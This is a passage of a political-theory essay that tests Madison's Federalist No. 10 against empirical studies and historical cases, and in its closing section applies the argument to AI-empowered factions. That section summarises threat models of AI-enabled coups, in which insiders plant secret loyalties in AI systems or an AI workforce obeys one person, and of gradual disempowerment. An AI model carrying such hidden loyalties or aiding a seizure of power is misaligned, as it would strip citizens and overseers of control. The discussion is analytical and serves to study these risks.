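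Civil war is also a poor measure of oppression. A minority that is too weak or frightened to fight does not appear in the data, so a tyranny that prevents all armed resistance is counted as peace. The American South under segregation, for example, would count as peaceful. Wars may also start for reasons that have little to do with rights, such as control of diamonds or oil.

Some researchers have tried to measure the treatment of groups more directly. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol (2008) found that polarization was also associated with genocide. Lars-Erik Cederman, Andreas Wimmer and Brian Min (2010) had experts record which ethnic groups shared executive power in each country from 1946 to 2005. Excluded groups were more likely to rebel, particularly if they were large or had recently lost power. In a 2009 companion study, the same researchers found more fighting among ethnic elites in governments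 where many of them shared power. Including more groups in government thus seems to make rebellion by outsiders less likely but conflict within the government more likely.

Barbara Harff (2003) examined which of 126 wars and regime collapses between 1955 and 1997 led to genocide or political mass murder. The odds were about two and a half times as high where the ruling elite came mainly from an ethnic minority. This result fits No. 10 less well than it fits Madison's warning that a third of the people might conquer the rest. The sample contains only countries already in crisis, so it provides little evidence about minority rule in calmer places, but rights are most at risk in a crisis.

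### Large countries and small ones

The simplest test of Madison's argument would be to check whether rights are safer in more populous countries. Steven Poe and Neal Tate (1994) did something close to this for 153 countries from 1980 to 1987. They used annual reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department to rate each government on a five-point scale for political imprisonment, torture, disappearances and killings. More populous countries had worse ratings, even after the researchers allowed for wealth, democracy and war.

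This result is hard to interpret because the rating partly depends on how many abuses the reports describe. Suppose the police kill one prisoner a year for every million people in two countries, one with a million people and the other with 300 million. The small country has one death to report and the large one has 300. A reader of the reports would probably call the killings rare in the small country and common in the large one, though citizens face the same risk in both.

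In *Country size and the rule of law: Resuscitating Montesquieu*, Gustav Hansson and Ola Olsson (2011) measured size by territory instead and found that countries with more land had a weaker rule of law. They suggest that courts and police serve people near the capital better than people far from it, and that large territories contain more minerals and other wealth worth seizing. Both explanations concern rulers and remote provinces and have little to do with majorities, so Madison could accept the finding as evidence for the upper limit on a republic's size that he described to Jefferson.

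Larry Diamond (1999) reported in *Developing Democracy* that countries with fewer than a million people were much more likely than larger ones to have free elections. Many of the small countries are islands that Britain once governed, and that history may explain more than their size does. For *Politics and Democracy in Microstates*, Wouter Veenendaal (2015) interviewed people in San Marino, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Seychelles and Palau. He found regular elections, but also leaders who dominated parliament and gave jobs to supporters, and citizens who hesitated to criticise people they met every day. Some of this fits Madison's warnings about small republics, but a rating based mainly on elections and formal liberties would miss much of it.

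Gerring and Veenendaal (2020) brought together a wide range of such comparisons in *Population and Politics*. Larger political units tended to have more contested elections and less concentrated power, but their people felt less attached to one another and took part less. The pattern also appeared among units within countries, which makes national history a less likely explanation. Much of this supports both Madison and Brutus, since larger units divide power more widely but leave citizens more distant from it. Madison hoped that contested elections and divided power would protect rights, but the evidence on them doesn't show that minorities fared better in larger units.

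Dahl's conclusion that experience refutes Madison on size thus goes further than these studies do, though none of them confirms Madison's view either. Other factors can easily outweigh any effect of population on rights. India and China each have about 1.4 billion people, but India has held competitive elections for most of its independent history, while China has never held them under its present rulers.

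### Why the number of groups is hard to test

In nearly all of this research, size and diversity tend to go along with other differences that could affect the results. A state with more people often has bigger cities, more universities, a more professional legislature and a different mix of religions, and researchers can allow only for the differences they have measured. Poor countries have more civil wars and, in Africa especially, more ethnic groups, which is why Fearon and Laitin's estimate of the link between diversity and civil war changed once they included income.

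Borders are also partly a result of the conflicts that researchers want to explain. Pakistan lost more than half its people when Bangladesh broke away in 1971, after the army had tried to overturn by force an election that the eastern majority had won. Both countries became more uniform, which a study beginning in 1972 would take as given. Countries stay large and varied when their groups manage to live together or their governments are strong enough to stop any group from leaving.

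Counting groups requires deciding which differences matter. Rwanda has two main groups, Hutu and Tutsi, and a small third, but it has nearly one if one counts by language or religion. In the 1960s Soviet ethnographers produced an atlas that relied heavily on language, and economists used it for decades. An American city has many groups by ancestry and perhaps only two by party. Leaders can also change the count by persuading people that a difference is important or that it isn't. A study may therefore find a link between polarization and fighting because fighting has taught people to see themselves as two camps.

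Daniel Posner (2004) studied the border between what are now Zambia and Malawi, which colonial administrators had drawn without regard to the Chewa and Tumbuka peoples living on both sides. He interviewed people in four nearby villages, one Chewa and one Tumbuka in each country. In Malawi the two groups were political opponents, and villagers were much less willing to marry or vote for members of the other group than in Zambia, where the groups regarded each other as allies. Posner argues that each group is a large enough part of Malawi's population to be a useful base for a party, while both are small in Zambia, where politicians from the east need to combine them.

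Of these studies, this is probably the best evidence for Madison's first mechanism, because the same two peoples behaved differently when their shares of the whole changed. Madison's claim about size also needs correcting, since Zambia and Malawi had about the same number of people and the variety of groups made the difference. But the study covers only one border and four villages, and Malawi's first president, Hastings Banda, had openly favoured the Chewa, which could explain some of the hostility there.

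Political units rarely change size, but in 2007 Denmark merged most of its 271 municipalities into larger ones, leaving 98. David Lassen and Søren Serritzlew (2011) compared surveys of residents before and after the mergers, using places whose boundaries did not change as a benchmark. People in the merged municipalities became noticeably less confident that they could understand local politics and take part in it. Danish local government is far from tyrannical, and confidence is only a small part of what citizens need to resist tyranny. Still, the result supports Brutus's expectation that people in a large republic would lose control over those who govern them. The study's design also separates the effect of size from the effects of wealth and history better than comparing countries does.

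## Four historical cases

Individual cases can show how an oppressive majority came together and why nobody stopped it, which statistical comparisons seldom do, but four cases reveal little about how often each outcome occurs. Virginia's quarrel over a church tax tests whether having many groups keeps any one of them from imposing itself on the rest. Slavery and segregation test whether a national government will restrain local majorities. The rise of two parties tests whether interests in a large country stay separate, and the partitions of Poland test whether a few strong rivals protect anyone besides themselves.

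### Virginia's church tax, 1776–86

Madison thought religion showed most clearly how variety protects people. In a speech to Virginia's ratifying convention on June 12, 1788, he called the multiplicity of sects "the best and only security for religious liberty in any society". He said a bill of rights would protect that liberty poorly if one sect had a majority. A few years earlier, he had taken part in a long fight over religious liberty.

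Before the Revolution the Church of England was Virginia's official church, and people of every denomination paid taxes to support it. Baptist preachers who defied the licensing law faced fines, beatings and jail, according to Debra Neill's *The Disestablishment of Religion in Virginia*. In 1776 the dissenters, meaning Protestants outside the official church, sent the new legislature a petition with ten thousand signatures, which *The Church and State Debate* describes as 125 pages long. That December the legislature stopped taxing dissenters for the church. The church, which soon took the name Protestant Episcopal, kept several privileges, including sole authority to perform marriages.

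The tax came back in November 1784 in a form that was harder to oppose. The resolution, reproduced in Encyclopedia Virginia's *Journal of the House of Delegates (1784—1785)*, called for "a moderate tax or contribution, annually" to support Christian churches in general. Patrick Henry chaired the committee that would draft the bill. Under such plans, each taxpayer could name the church that received the money, so every denomination stood to gain something. Minorities could combine into a majority, much as the farmers did in Buchanan and Tullock's road example.

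For a few months this nearly worked. The Hanover Presbytery, which oversaw Virginia's Presbyterian churches, had opposed such a tax in 1777 but now accepted one that treated denominations equally. The historian H. J. Eckenrode thought its leaders expected the tax to pass anyway and wanted the most liberal version they could get. Then the House passed a law incorporating the Episcopal Church, and Presbyterians saw it as new favouritism. Madison disliked this law but voted for it, because he thought its defeat would strengthen the campaign for the tax.

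The House also put off the tax bill until the next session so that the public could comment, and angry Presbyterian congregations demanded an explanation from their clergy. In 1785 the presbytery voted unanimously against any tax for religion. Madison told Jefferson that the clergy had acted from "a fear of their laity or a jealousy of the episcopalians" (*The Writings, vol. 2 (1783-1787)*). He added that the two sects now hated each other and that he was "far from being sorry for it", because only a coalition between them could endanger religious rights.

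The letter is good evidence for Madison's first mechanism, since a participant describes an oppressive majority failing to form because its likely members distrusted each other. It also shows that this protection was weak, because Madison thought two of Virginia's several denominations could have imposed the tax together.

The rest of the campaign depended on groups working together. A Baptist committee urged every county that had not yet sent a petition to send one, the Presbyterians called a statewide convention, and Madison wrote a protest and asked friends to keep his authorship secret. Several delegates who had voted for the bill lost their seats. Neill counts more than a hundred petitions, only eleven in favour of the tax, with signatures running twelve to one against. *The Church and State Debate* counts ninety petitions, nearly three to one against. The legislature dropped the bill,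 and in January 1786 it passed Jefferson's Statute for Establishing Religious Freedom.

None of this needed an extended republic. Virginia had the largest of the state governments that Madison distrusted, but it was small enough for ministers to organise counties by letter and by meeting. Greater distance would have made it harder for the tax's supporters to act together, but also for the Baptists and Presbyterians. The episode therefore supports Madison's private point that a republic should be neither too small nor too large better than it supports the simpler claim that larger is safer.

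Variety alone also doesn't explain why the dissenters turned down their share of the money. They were partly jealous of the Episcopalians, but their petitions mostly appealed to equal rights of conscience, and the Presbyterians had said in 1777 that taking such money would be dishonest. Zachariah Johnson, the Presbyterian who chaired the House committee on religion, said he would become a dissenter the day the law made Presbyterianism the established religion. In 1788 he told the ratifying convention that the variety of sects was a great security for religious liberty, so he evidently thought that variety and principle went together.

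The Library of Congress notes that similar taxes took effect in Massachusetts, Connecticut and New Hampshire, and that Maryland and Georgia passed them but did not put them into practice. Congregationalists dominated the three New England states, and Massachusetts kept its system until 1833. This pattern fits Madison's theory, but five states is a small sample, and New England also had a much longer habit of town-supported churches.

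### Slavery, segregation and the missing veto

The legislature that passed the statute on religious freedom also received petitions, mostly from Methodists, for the gradual abolition of slavery. Madison told Jefferson that the members treated the petitions with every indignity short of throwing them under the table. Enslaved people made up about two fifths of Virginia's population, but they had no votes to offer an ally.

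According to his own notes of the Philadelphia convention, Madison named colour as a ground of oppression. The historian Mary Sarah Bilder (2017), in *What Did the Constitutional Convention Do with Slavery?*, points out that no other note-taker recorded the sentence and that it is on a sheet unlike the one around it. She suggests that Madison may have written it in 1789 or 1790. Even if he said it in Philadelphia, the sentence describes slavery as oppressive without proposing to end it.

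According to his own notes, Madison told the delegates on July 14 that the real difference of interests lay between North and South, and that slavery "formed the line of discrimination". On the country's worst oppression, therefore, the extended republic had two large blocs instead of many small ones. White southerners who quarrelled over debts or religion mostly agreed about slavery.

The Constitution made the southern bloc stronger by counting three fifths of enslaved people when dividing up House seats. A state with 600,000 free people and 400,000 enslaved people counted as 840,000, so it had 40 percent more representatives than a free state with the same free population. The delegates also ruled out any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress end the slave trade.

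Madison had wanted the national veto to stop oppression inside a state. In his October 1787 letter to Jefferson, he wrote that he expected the general government to "hold a pretty even balance between the parties of particular States". A congressman from Pennsylvania had nothing to gain from cheating Rhode Island's creditors and could judge that state's paper money fairly. On June 8 only Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and Virginia, the largest states, voted for a veto over every state law that Congress thought improper. The convention returned to the idea several times, and Madison told Jefferson that it finally failed "by a bare majority".

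Madison had other doubts about relying on courts besides the cost of an appeal. He wrote that stopping a bad law is easier than voiding it later, and that a state willing to violate the Union's rights would not readily obey federal judges, so the federal government would have to use force. In 1957 President Eisenhower sent soldiers to Little Rock, Arkansas, after the governor defied a court order to admit nine Black students to a high school.

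Before the Civil War, Congress would probably not have used the veto to help enslaved people. From 1836 to 1844 the House set aside antislavery petitions without discussing them. In 1846 and 1847 it voted to keep slavery out of any territory won from Mexico, but the measure failed both times in the Senate, where slave states held about half the seats. A hostile Congress could also have vetoed state laws that protected Black people, such as Pennsylvania's law making it a crime to seize Black residents and carry them off as runaways. The Supreme Court struck that law down in 1842.

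The Fourteenth Amendment (1868) gave the national government much of the power Madison had wanted. It forbade the states to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws and allowed Congress to enforce this. For several years federal troops and prosecutors protected Black voters in the South. Then many northern voters lost interest, the last troops guarding southern statehouses withdrew in 1877, and the Supreme Court read the amendment narrowly. White southerners took the vote away from most Black citizens and segregated schools, trains and much else. White people were a local majority in most southern states but a minority in Mississippi and South Carolina.

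White southerners who supported segregation were a national minority, the kind of faction Madison expected the majority to outvote. The House passed bills against lynching in 1922, 1937 and 1940. None passed the Senate, where ending a filibuster, the practice of prolonging debate to block a vote, took a two-thirds majority. The eleven former Confederate states had only 22 of the 96 senators, so they needed help from senators who cared more about other issues. Carey's jury of uninvolved legislators could have settled the matter, but too many of them did not pursue it.

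The country's size did eventually help. Between the 1910s and 1970, about six million Black southerners moved north and west, to states where they could vote and where both parties had reason to court them. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964 and the Voting Rights Act in 1965. The second law required places with a record of discrimination to get federal approval before changing their election rules, which is close to Madison's proposed veto over state laws, though limited to one subject. It also suspended literacy tests and sent federal officials to register voters. In Mississippi, the share of Black adults registered to vote rose from about 7 percent to about 60 percent within three years. The Supreme Court disabled the approval requirement in 2013.

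This history counts heavily against the claim that size and variety alone protect people. It fits better with the fuller argument in Madison's letter, in which the national government needs the power to intervene within the states. That argument assumes a national majority willing to use the power, and for most of the years between 1787 and 1965 there wasn't one.

### Many interests, two parties

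In the 1790s Madison worked to overcome the distance that No. 10 had relied on. His essay "Public Opinion" describes good roads, a free press and the circulation of newspapers as "equivalent to a contraction of territorial limits". He and Jefferson helped the poet Philip Freneau start a national newspaper, which attacked Hamilton's policies. By 1792 Madison was describing a country of two parties, one that favored the rich and his own, which believed that people could govern themselves.

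Madison had come to fear a minority faction in office more than an unjust majority, as Dahl noted, and events in 1798 seemed to support his view. That year the Federalists, Hamilton's party, passed the Sedition Act, which made false and malicious criticism of the government a crime. The House vote was 44 to 41, and courts convicted about ten people, all critics of the Federalists. The country's variety of interests had not prevented the law. Jefferson and Madison's Republicans won the election of 1800 and let it expire. Around 1821 Madison wrote that parties are "a natural offspring of Freedom".

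American elections tend to push interests into two parties because only one candidate wins each seat. If three parties take 40, 35 and 25 percent of the vote, the party with 40 wins, so the other two have a strong reason to merge. A merged party has to hold together people who disagree about many things, so it may not become the kind of solid bloc that Madison feared, and for much of American history the two parties did not.

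Parties did weaken the arrangement in No. 51 meant to make officials check one another. Madison assumed that members of Congress would defend Congress because their own ambitions depended on its power. In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that officials follow their party instead. NYU Law's *A Theory of Government Reenvisioned* summarises their thesis as the claim that competition between parties drives government more than competition between branches. The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) gives the usual example, in which Republicans in Congress resist a Democratic president and Democrats resist a Republican one. When one party holds the presidency and both houses, the branches keep their separate legal powers, but officials have less reason to use them against each other.

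How strong this effect is depends on how united the parties are. In 1937 Democrats held more than three quarters of the Senate, but it still voted 70 to 20 to send back to committee Franklin Roosevelt's plan to add justices to the Supreme Court. Such revolts are rarer in disciplined parties. Levinson and Pildes therefore considered giving the opposition party powers such as the right to start investigations, so that some checks would remain when one party controls everything.

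The political scientist Lee Drutman (2020) makes the more basic complaint that two is an especially bad number of parties. He cites Voltaire's remark, which Madison liked to repeat, that if England had one religion there would be a danger of despotism, and if it had two they would cut each other's throats, but it had thirty and they lived in peace. In politics, Drutman argues, a single faction can oppress everyone else and two will fight over which of them gets to oppress, but when there are many, none can hope to dominate, so none needs to fear domination.

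Drutman calls the resulting pattern a doom loop. When one party makes an aggressive move, such as blocking a Supreme Court nominee, the other sees a harsher reply as justified, such as adding seats to the court. He thinks the loop depends on close competition for control of government. From 1968 to 1992 the Democrats ran the House and Republicans usually held the White House, so neither expected full control and both had reason to bargain. After 1994 either party could win full control at the next election, and the one out of power had more to gain from its rival's failure than from a compromise.

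The country has had the same two main parties since the 1860s, however, so their number cannot explain a conflict that sharpened in the 1990s. Drutman answers that the older parties were loose alliances of state organisations. Drutman and Faraji (2024), in *The two-party doom loop*, describe something like a four-party system, in which liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats could join different majorities on different subjects. This is a good explanation, but it makes overlap between the parties matter more than their number, which also fits Miller's argument about cross-cutting divisions.

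During the calmer period, northern Democrats needed southern segregationists to win the House, which gave them a reason to leave civil rights alone. The same looseness in the parties later helped to pass the civil rights laws, since Republicans could join northern Democrats against southern ones. Drutman notes that a larger share of Republicans than of Democrats voted for both acts. He also dates the sorting of the parties from these laws, so the era of compromise ended partly because Congress abandoned a compromise that had denied Black southerners their rights.

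Drutman's remedy is proportional representation, in which each district elects several members and parties win seats roughly in line with their votes. Drutman and Wegman (2025), in *How to Fix America's Two-Party Problem*, explain that more parties become viable when candidates need fewer votes to win. In a district with one seat, a candidate needs just over half the votes to be sure of winning. With five seats and ranked ballots, just over a sixth is enough, because no more than five candidates can each have that many. This system does not always produce more parties, though. Malta uses it, and two parties have held nearly all the seats there since the 1960s.

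Defenders of a two-party system usually want broad parties. RealClearWire's *Should We End the Two Party System* (2022) argues that factions inside the parties used to combine with and check one another, and notes that Richard Nixon resigned in 1974 because members of his own party no longer wished to defend him. The Liberal Patriot's *What Can Federalist No. 10 Teach Us About Contemporary Politics?* proposes more political competition and more ideological diversity within each party. Under this arrangement many interests survive, but much of the bargaining takes place inside the parties.

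The political scientists Frances Rosenbluth and Ian Shapiro offer a different defence in *Responsible Parties* (2018). Their reasoning resembles Olson's about encompassing groups, since a party that needs about half the voters has to weigh most of the costs of its programme, while a small party can leave others to bear them. They also want strong leaders, whereas the defenders of internal factions want members who can defy their leaders.

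The case for broad parties depends on the parties staying broad, and in the United States they did not. Drutman's case depends on a coalition of several parties treating those it leaves out better, which is not guaranteed either. Five parties can form a bare majority at the expense of the rest, as students did in the bargaining experiments. The advantage of having more parties, as Miller described, is that a party that loses now may be a partner later.

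### The partitions of Poland, 1772–95

The partitions of Poland are a poor test of Federalist No. 10, which concerns citizens who vote under shared laws. Weak states in eighteenth-century Europe had no common government to appeal to and, unlike a party that loses an American election, no assurance that they could try again in two years. The partitions are a much better test of the belief that a few strong rivals will keep one another from harming others.

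Madison cited the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, one of the largest countries in Europe, in Federalist No. 14 as proof that a national assembly could govern a wide territory. Its nobles, somewhat under a tenth of the population, elected the king and sat in a parliament called the Sejm. Any one deputy could object to a bill and end the session, which cancelled everything the session had passed. This protected nobles from a majority of their fellow nobles, but a foreign government needed to bribe only one deputy. From 1733 to 1763, under King Augustus III, only one Sejm passed any laws. In 1764 Russia and Prussia agreed to keep the rule in place.

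Poland had more than twice as many people as Prussia, but in the 1760s its army had fewer than 20,000 men and Prussia's had more than 150,000. Madison's warning that the larger side does not necessarily win a contest of force applies here to countries.

Russia alone dominated Poland in the 1760s, and its neighbours had reason to keep it from taking the country outright. When Russia began winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, Austria threatened to intervene to stop Russian expansion in the Balkans. Frederick II of Prussia, Russia's ally, did not want to be drawn into the fighting, so he proposed that Russia take land from Poland instead, and that Prussia and Austria take matching shares to keep the balance of power.

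Russia, Prussia and Austria signed the treaties partitioning Poland in August 1772. Poland lost nearly a third of its territory and more than a third of its people. Prussia took the least land, but its share joined two separated parts of the Prussian kingdom and gave it control over most of Poland's foreign trade. Madison wrote in Federalist No. 19 that Poland's neighbours had "had the mercy to disburden it of one third of its people".

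The three powers did check one another. None gained enough to threaten the other two, and they fought no war among themselves over Poland. But each cared about how much it had compared with its rivals, and equal gains at Poland's expense preserved that balance as well as leaving Poland alone would have. They were like the two strong members in the junta model, who cannot eliminate each other and can therefore safely remove a weaker third.

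Poland's alliance with one of Russia's rivals did little to protect it. In 1790 Prussia signed a defensive alliance with Poland against Russia. The next year the Poles adopted a constitution that abolished the single-deputy veto, and in 1792 Russia invaded to undo it. Prussia refused to help, and in 1793 it joined Russia in a second partition. Austria, which was at war with revolutionary France, gained no territory. After a Polish uprising in 1794, all three powers divided what remained, and there was no independent Polish state again until 1918.

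Rivalry among great powers has sometimes protected a weak neighbour. When Belgium broke away from the Netherlands in 1830, the French diplomat Talleyrand suggested dividing it up. Britain refused, and in 1839 Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia guaranteed Belgium's neutrality, which lasted until Germany invaded in 1914. Britain wanted to keep the Belgian coast out of the hands of any strong power, not to take territory itself, so a partition would have defeated its purpose. Poland's three neighbours, by contrast, could each annex land next to their own.

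A weak third party therefore seems safest when at least one strong party would lose from any division of the spoils. More strong powers do not protect it if each accepts a share. At the Berlin conference of 1884 and 1885, fourteen states agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African ruler took part.

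## Whether the argument carries over to a few AI-empowered factions

An AI-empowered faction is a company, state or group whose power comes more from control of advanced AI than from the number of its supporters. Poland's neighbours held one another in check with armies, whereas the few companies that lead in AI have large data centres and models that businesses and governments rely on. Federalist No. 10 doesn't support the conclusion that such factions will fail to restrain one another simply because they are few, though some of Madison's other writings support a similar fear.

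### What follows from No. 10

Madison wrote that the fewer the parties in a society, "the more frequently will a majority be found of the same party". He meant a majority of voting citizens. An AI company has some thousands of employees, and even with its investors and like-minded customers it would be a minority faction in a large country. Madison expected the majority to outvote such a faction, however few rivals it had.

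Madison argued that oppressive majorities become less likely as factions multiply, without naming a minimum number of factions. Four factions may be more likely than forty to produce an oppressive majority, but they can still avoid one. His argument also concerns why such majorities fail to form, whereas the worry about AI is whether strong rivals will actively stop one another.

The pessimistic conclusion follows only if AI gives a small group more power than voters can take away, the holders of that power gain more by sharing the spoils than by blocking one another, and nobody else can stop them. Madison came close to the first condition in "Vices", where he wrote that a third of the people might conquer the rest. The other conditions are claims about AI and incentives, and No. 10 contains no evidence for or against them.

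No. 10 does apply directly when a majority uses AI. If a party with 55 percent of the voters orders the tax agency's software to search hardest for fraud in districts that voted against it, the danger is an ordinary majority faction with better tools, and the variety of interests among the party's voters matters as much as it did in 1787.

*Will Americans Control AI, or Will AI Control Us?*, an essay in favour of a larger House of Representatives, cites Federalist No. 10 against the AI companies. It argues that a few giant companies can easily watch, persuade and reward a House of only 435 members, each with about 780,000 constituents. At one member for every 30,000 people, the House would have about 11,300 members, and a company that spent $1 million on each member of a bare majority would need $5.7 billion instead of $218 million. But No. 10 is mainly about the size of the country, and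 Madison thought assemblies could be too large. In No. 58 he warned that the bigger an assembly is, the fewer people run it. If he was right, a company could spend its money on the leaders alone.

### Opinions that come from the same few models

Madison's argument depends on many interests that do not move together. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 percent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, which let a company's own software call a model. The effective number of suppliers is therefore below four, however the three divide that share. The paper warns that a failure in one of these services could cause failures at many companies at once.

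The same may happen to political opinions if people take their views from the same few models. If 25 independent groups of voters each favour an unjust law with probability 0.3, a majority of the groups favours it about 2 percent of the time. Suppose instead that 15 of the groups follow one of three models, five groups to each, and that each model leads its groups to favour the law with probability 0.3. The chance of a majority for the law rises to 14 percent. If all 15 groups follow the same model, it is 30 percent. Real people argue with their sources and ignore much of what they read, so these figures exaggerate the effect.

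A shared source can also protect people. If every leading model explained clearly what a bill would do to the minority it targets, each group might be less likely to favour the bill. The public's safety would then depend partly on how a few developers chose to train their models.

AI can make opinions more varied too. A fishing town or a small church can now get competent advice on what a 900-page bill would do to it, which once took a lawyer. An assistant can also help voters learn quickly about small losses, which Downs thought they wouldn't bother to do. Olson's problem remains, because knowing about a $10 loss gives a household little more reason to campaign against it.

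AI might also reduce the variety of interests that comes from different kinds of property and work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, note that labour has received about 60 percent of American national income for over a century, and argue that the share could fall towards zero if AI replaces human workers. If most people lived on the same government payment, they would have much the same interest in its size. They would form a large majority with one shared aim, which Madison hoped an extended republic would lack. This majority would be a faction if its demands wronged the owners of the machines, and people would disagree about that as they disagreed about paper money.

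### Plots that need fewer people

AI makes it easier to find people with the same aim, write to each in their own language and agree on a plan. This helps both an unjust majority and citizens who want to resist their government, so if both sides gained equally, a large republic might be no more dangerous than before.

AI may help a state more than it helps people protesting against it. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state with advanced AI could predict protests and shut them down before they put any pressure on it. Protest organisers have to make themselves known to strangers, while surveillance software can work unseen.

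A small group that wants to seize power may gain the most from AI, because AI could let it act without accomplices. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar note that a coup has always needed the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom can refuse or warn others. They argue that AI systems able to do these people's jobs would remove that obstacle. The head of a state or company might command an AI workforce loyal to one person. Insiders might plant secret loyalties in systems that the army or other companies then adopt. Or a few people might keep the best systems for themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons and break into computers.

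Plotters who needed fewer accomplices would also be less hampered by the distrust that Madison expected among them. If each accomplice independently has a 99 percent chance of keeping the secret, a plot stays secret about 90 percent of the time with ten people but less than 1 percent of the time with 500.

Software can also refuse orders, if developers train it to. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to build systems that will not help with a coup, and to let outsiders test for hidden loyalties. A million copies of a model that all refused would hinder a coup more than a million soldiers, some of whom would obey. But the copies are alike, so anyone who can retrain one can retrain them all, whereas a general who plans a coup has to win over officers one at a time. The protection therefore depends on controlling who can alter the system.

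The urgency of the danger depends on how much of an army's and a civil service's work AI can take over, and how soon. A plotter who still needs human pilots, guards and mechanics still partly faces the old difficulty of getting people to cooperate. The argument does not require AI systems to have aims of their own, which makes it easier to accept than many other warnings about AI.

### Power without numbers

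In No. 10, Madison equated the most numerous party with the most powerful one. Kulveit and colleagues explain why this has held as well as it has. People influence governments deliberately, by voting and protesting, but also because governments need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police who are willing to work. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, they argue that this need gave rulers a reason to educate people and extend political rights.

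They compare a future state that lives on AI profits to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on its citizens. Suppose a quarter of a country's workers stop paying taxes in protest. A government that gets 80 percent of its revenue from workers loses 20 percent of its income, while one that gets 10 percent from them loses only 2.5 percent and can ignore the protest. If AI also replaces police and soldiers, the government no longer has to worry that they will side with the protesters.

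The evidence from oil is mixed. Michael Ross (2001) found that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway had been a democracy for decades before it found oil and remained one. Institutions that already work may survive when a government needs its taxpayers less. But Norway still needed civil servants and soldiers who could have refused an unlawful order, and AI might replace such people.

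Kulveit and colleagues also answer the objection that the economy, culture and the state will keep one another in check. They reply that these systems can influence one another for harm as easily as for good. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to shape laws and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one system can also create a weakness in another. If the state makes payments to people who lose their jobs to AI, they have an income, but the state gains economic leverage over them.

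This is a good argument against assuming that checks will work, but it doesn't show that they must fail. American courts and state governments eventually acted against the tobacco companies, which agreed in 1998 to pay 46 states more than $200 billion. That took decades, during which the companies still needed human jurors, customers and employees. The argument is therefore strongest for changes that happen faster than courts can act, or that remove the people who would have acted.

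*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind and notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose influence. But AI companies need chip factories, power stations, paying customers and courts that enforce contracts, and a country in turmoil may not keep supplying these. The process might therefore stall before it is complete, though the turmoil would also do harm.

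AI could also give ordinary people more power, if they have strong AI systems of their own. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, thinks a world of abundance and unprecedented freedom is possible, and treats a concentrated world economy and the collapse of democratic institutions as an unlikely but extreme risk. *All Watched Over* (2026) is more pessimistic about decentralisation. Computers shrank after the 1960s and spread into homes, but more capable AI has so far required more chips, data and electricity. Governments and companies are also placing more restrictions on closed models, which their owners do not release for others to run.

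Equal access to a good model can also leave people very unequal, because some can run it on a much larger scale than others. A ministry might run a million copies while a citizen runs one. For Madison's argument, how computing capacity is divided probably matters more than how many people have an account.

### Governments that rely on the firms they regulate

Madison wanted a government that was neutral between factions and still under the citizens' control. AI could let a small staff at a legislature or court audit a large company, but could also make the government dependent on the companies it is supposed to audit.

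*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) applies Madison's ideas to this problem. It treats advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor beside the people, the state and businesses, and lists how each can check the others. The state can regulate companies, break up monopolies and withhold public contracts. Companies can lobby the state, capture its regulators and run the computing infrastructure it uses. People can vote, strike, sue and refuse to adopt a system. The paper proposes dividing authority over AI between levels of government, as a federation does, with monitoring that triggers action when one actor grows too strong in some field. It also proposes that emergency uses of AI expire automatically.

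Their scheme resembles Federalist No. 51 more than No. 10, because it relies on means of resistance and very little on the multitude of interests. But Madison also wanted each official to have a personal motive for resisting, and a list of available checks doesn't supply one. Counting AI as a separate actor may also overstate the number of rivals. A company and its AI are one faction if the AI does what the company wants, and if it doesn't, the company has lost control of it, which would be strange to count as a safeguard.

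Governments rely on AI companies as suppliers, and the companies rely on governments for permits, electricity and protection from theft. Which side has more leverage depends largely on which can replace the other faster. A government has more leverage if it could change suppliers in a month and the developer earns half its revenue from public contracts. The developer has more if changing suppliers would take three years and the contracts are 2 percent of its revenue.

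Anthropic has published what it calls a constitution, which describes how its Claude models should think and behave. *The Enlightened Absolutists* objects that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces this document and can rewrite it at will, with "no separation of powers, no external enforcement". Madison's definition of tyranny in Federalist No. 47 fits companies badly, because any company that sets its own rules would meet it. Customers can leave for a competitor, unless only one good supplier remains. But people can't leave if a bank or a benefits office uses the model to judge their applications.

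### One holder of AI or several

Some people want the United States and its allies to combine their work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) into a single project. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) examines this proposal. The best argument for one project is that rivals racing one another may neglect safety. A single project would also give spies fewer targets, and critics of having several projects argue that security would be only as good as that of the weakest project.

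But when there are several projects, people at the others have the expertise to notice wrongdoing at any one of them and a reason to expose it. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best systems instead of withholding them, so the rest of the world is less far behind. A single project would probably be closely tied to the American government, which would leave fewer independent centres of power. Its designers could add checks and balances, but these would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to abandon.

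Forethought judges that combining the projects would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but calls the question very uncertain. China might respond by speeding up, and attackers might try harder to steal from one large project than from several smaller ones. *ai centralization and the one ring* presents only the case against centralisation, but it acknowledges that having several developers may make it harder to agree on high safety standards.

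Rivalry with China is the usual reason for accepting more concentration of power. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) considers a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and concludes that even an American victory would probably not leave power distributed in a way that preserves liberal democracy. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) argues that the United States can beat China at the frontier of AI but not at centralisation, because centralising does an authoritarian government no harm at home. These are good reasons to take the harms of centralising into account. They would be less persuasive if a centralised rival could gain an irreversible lead, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

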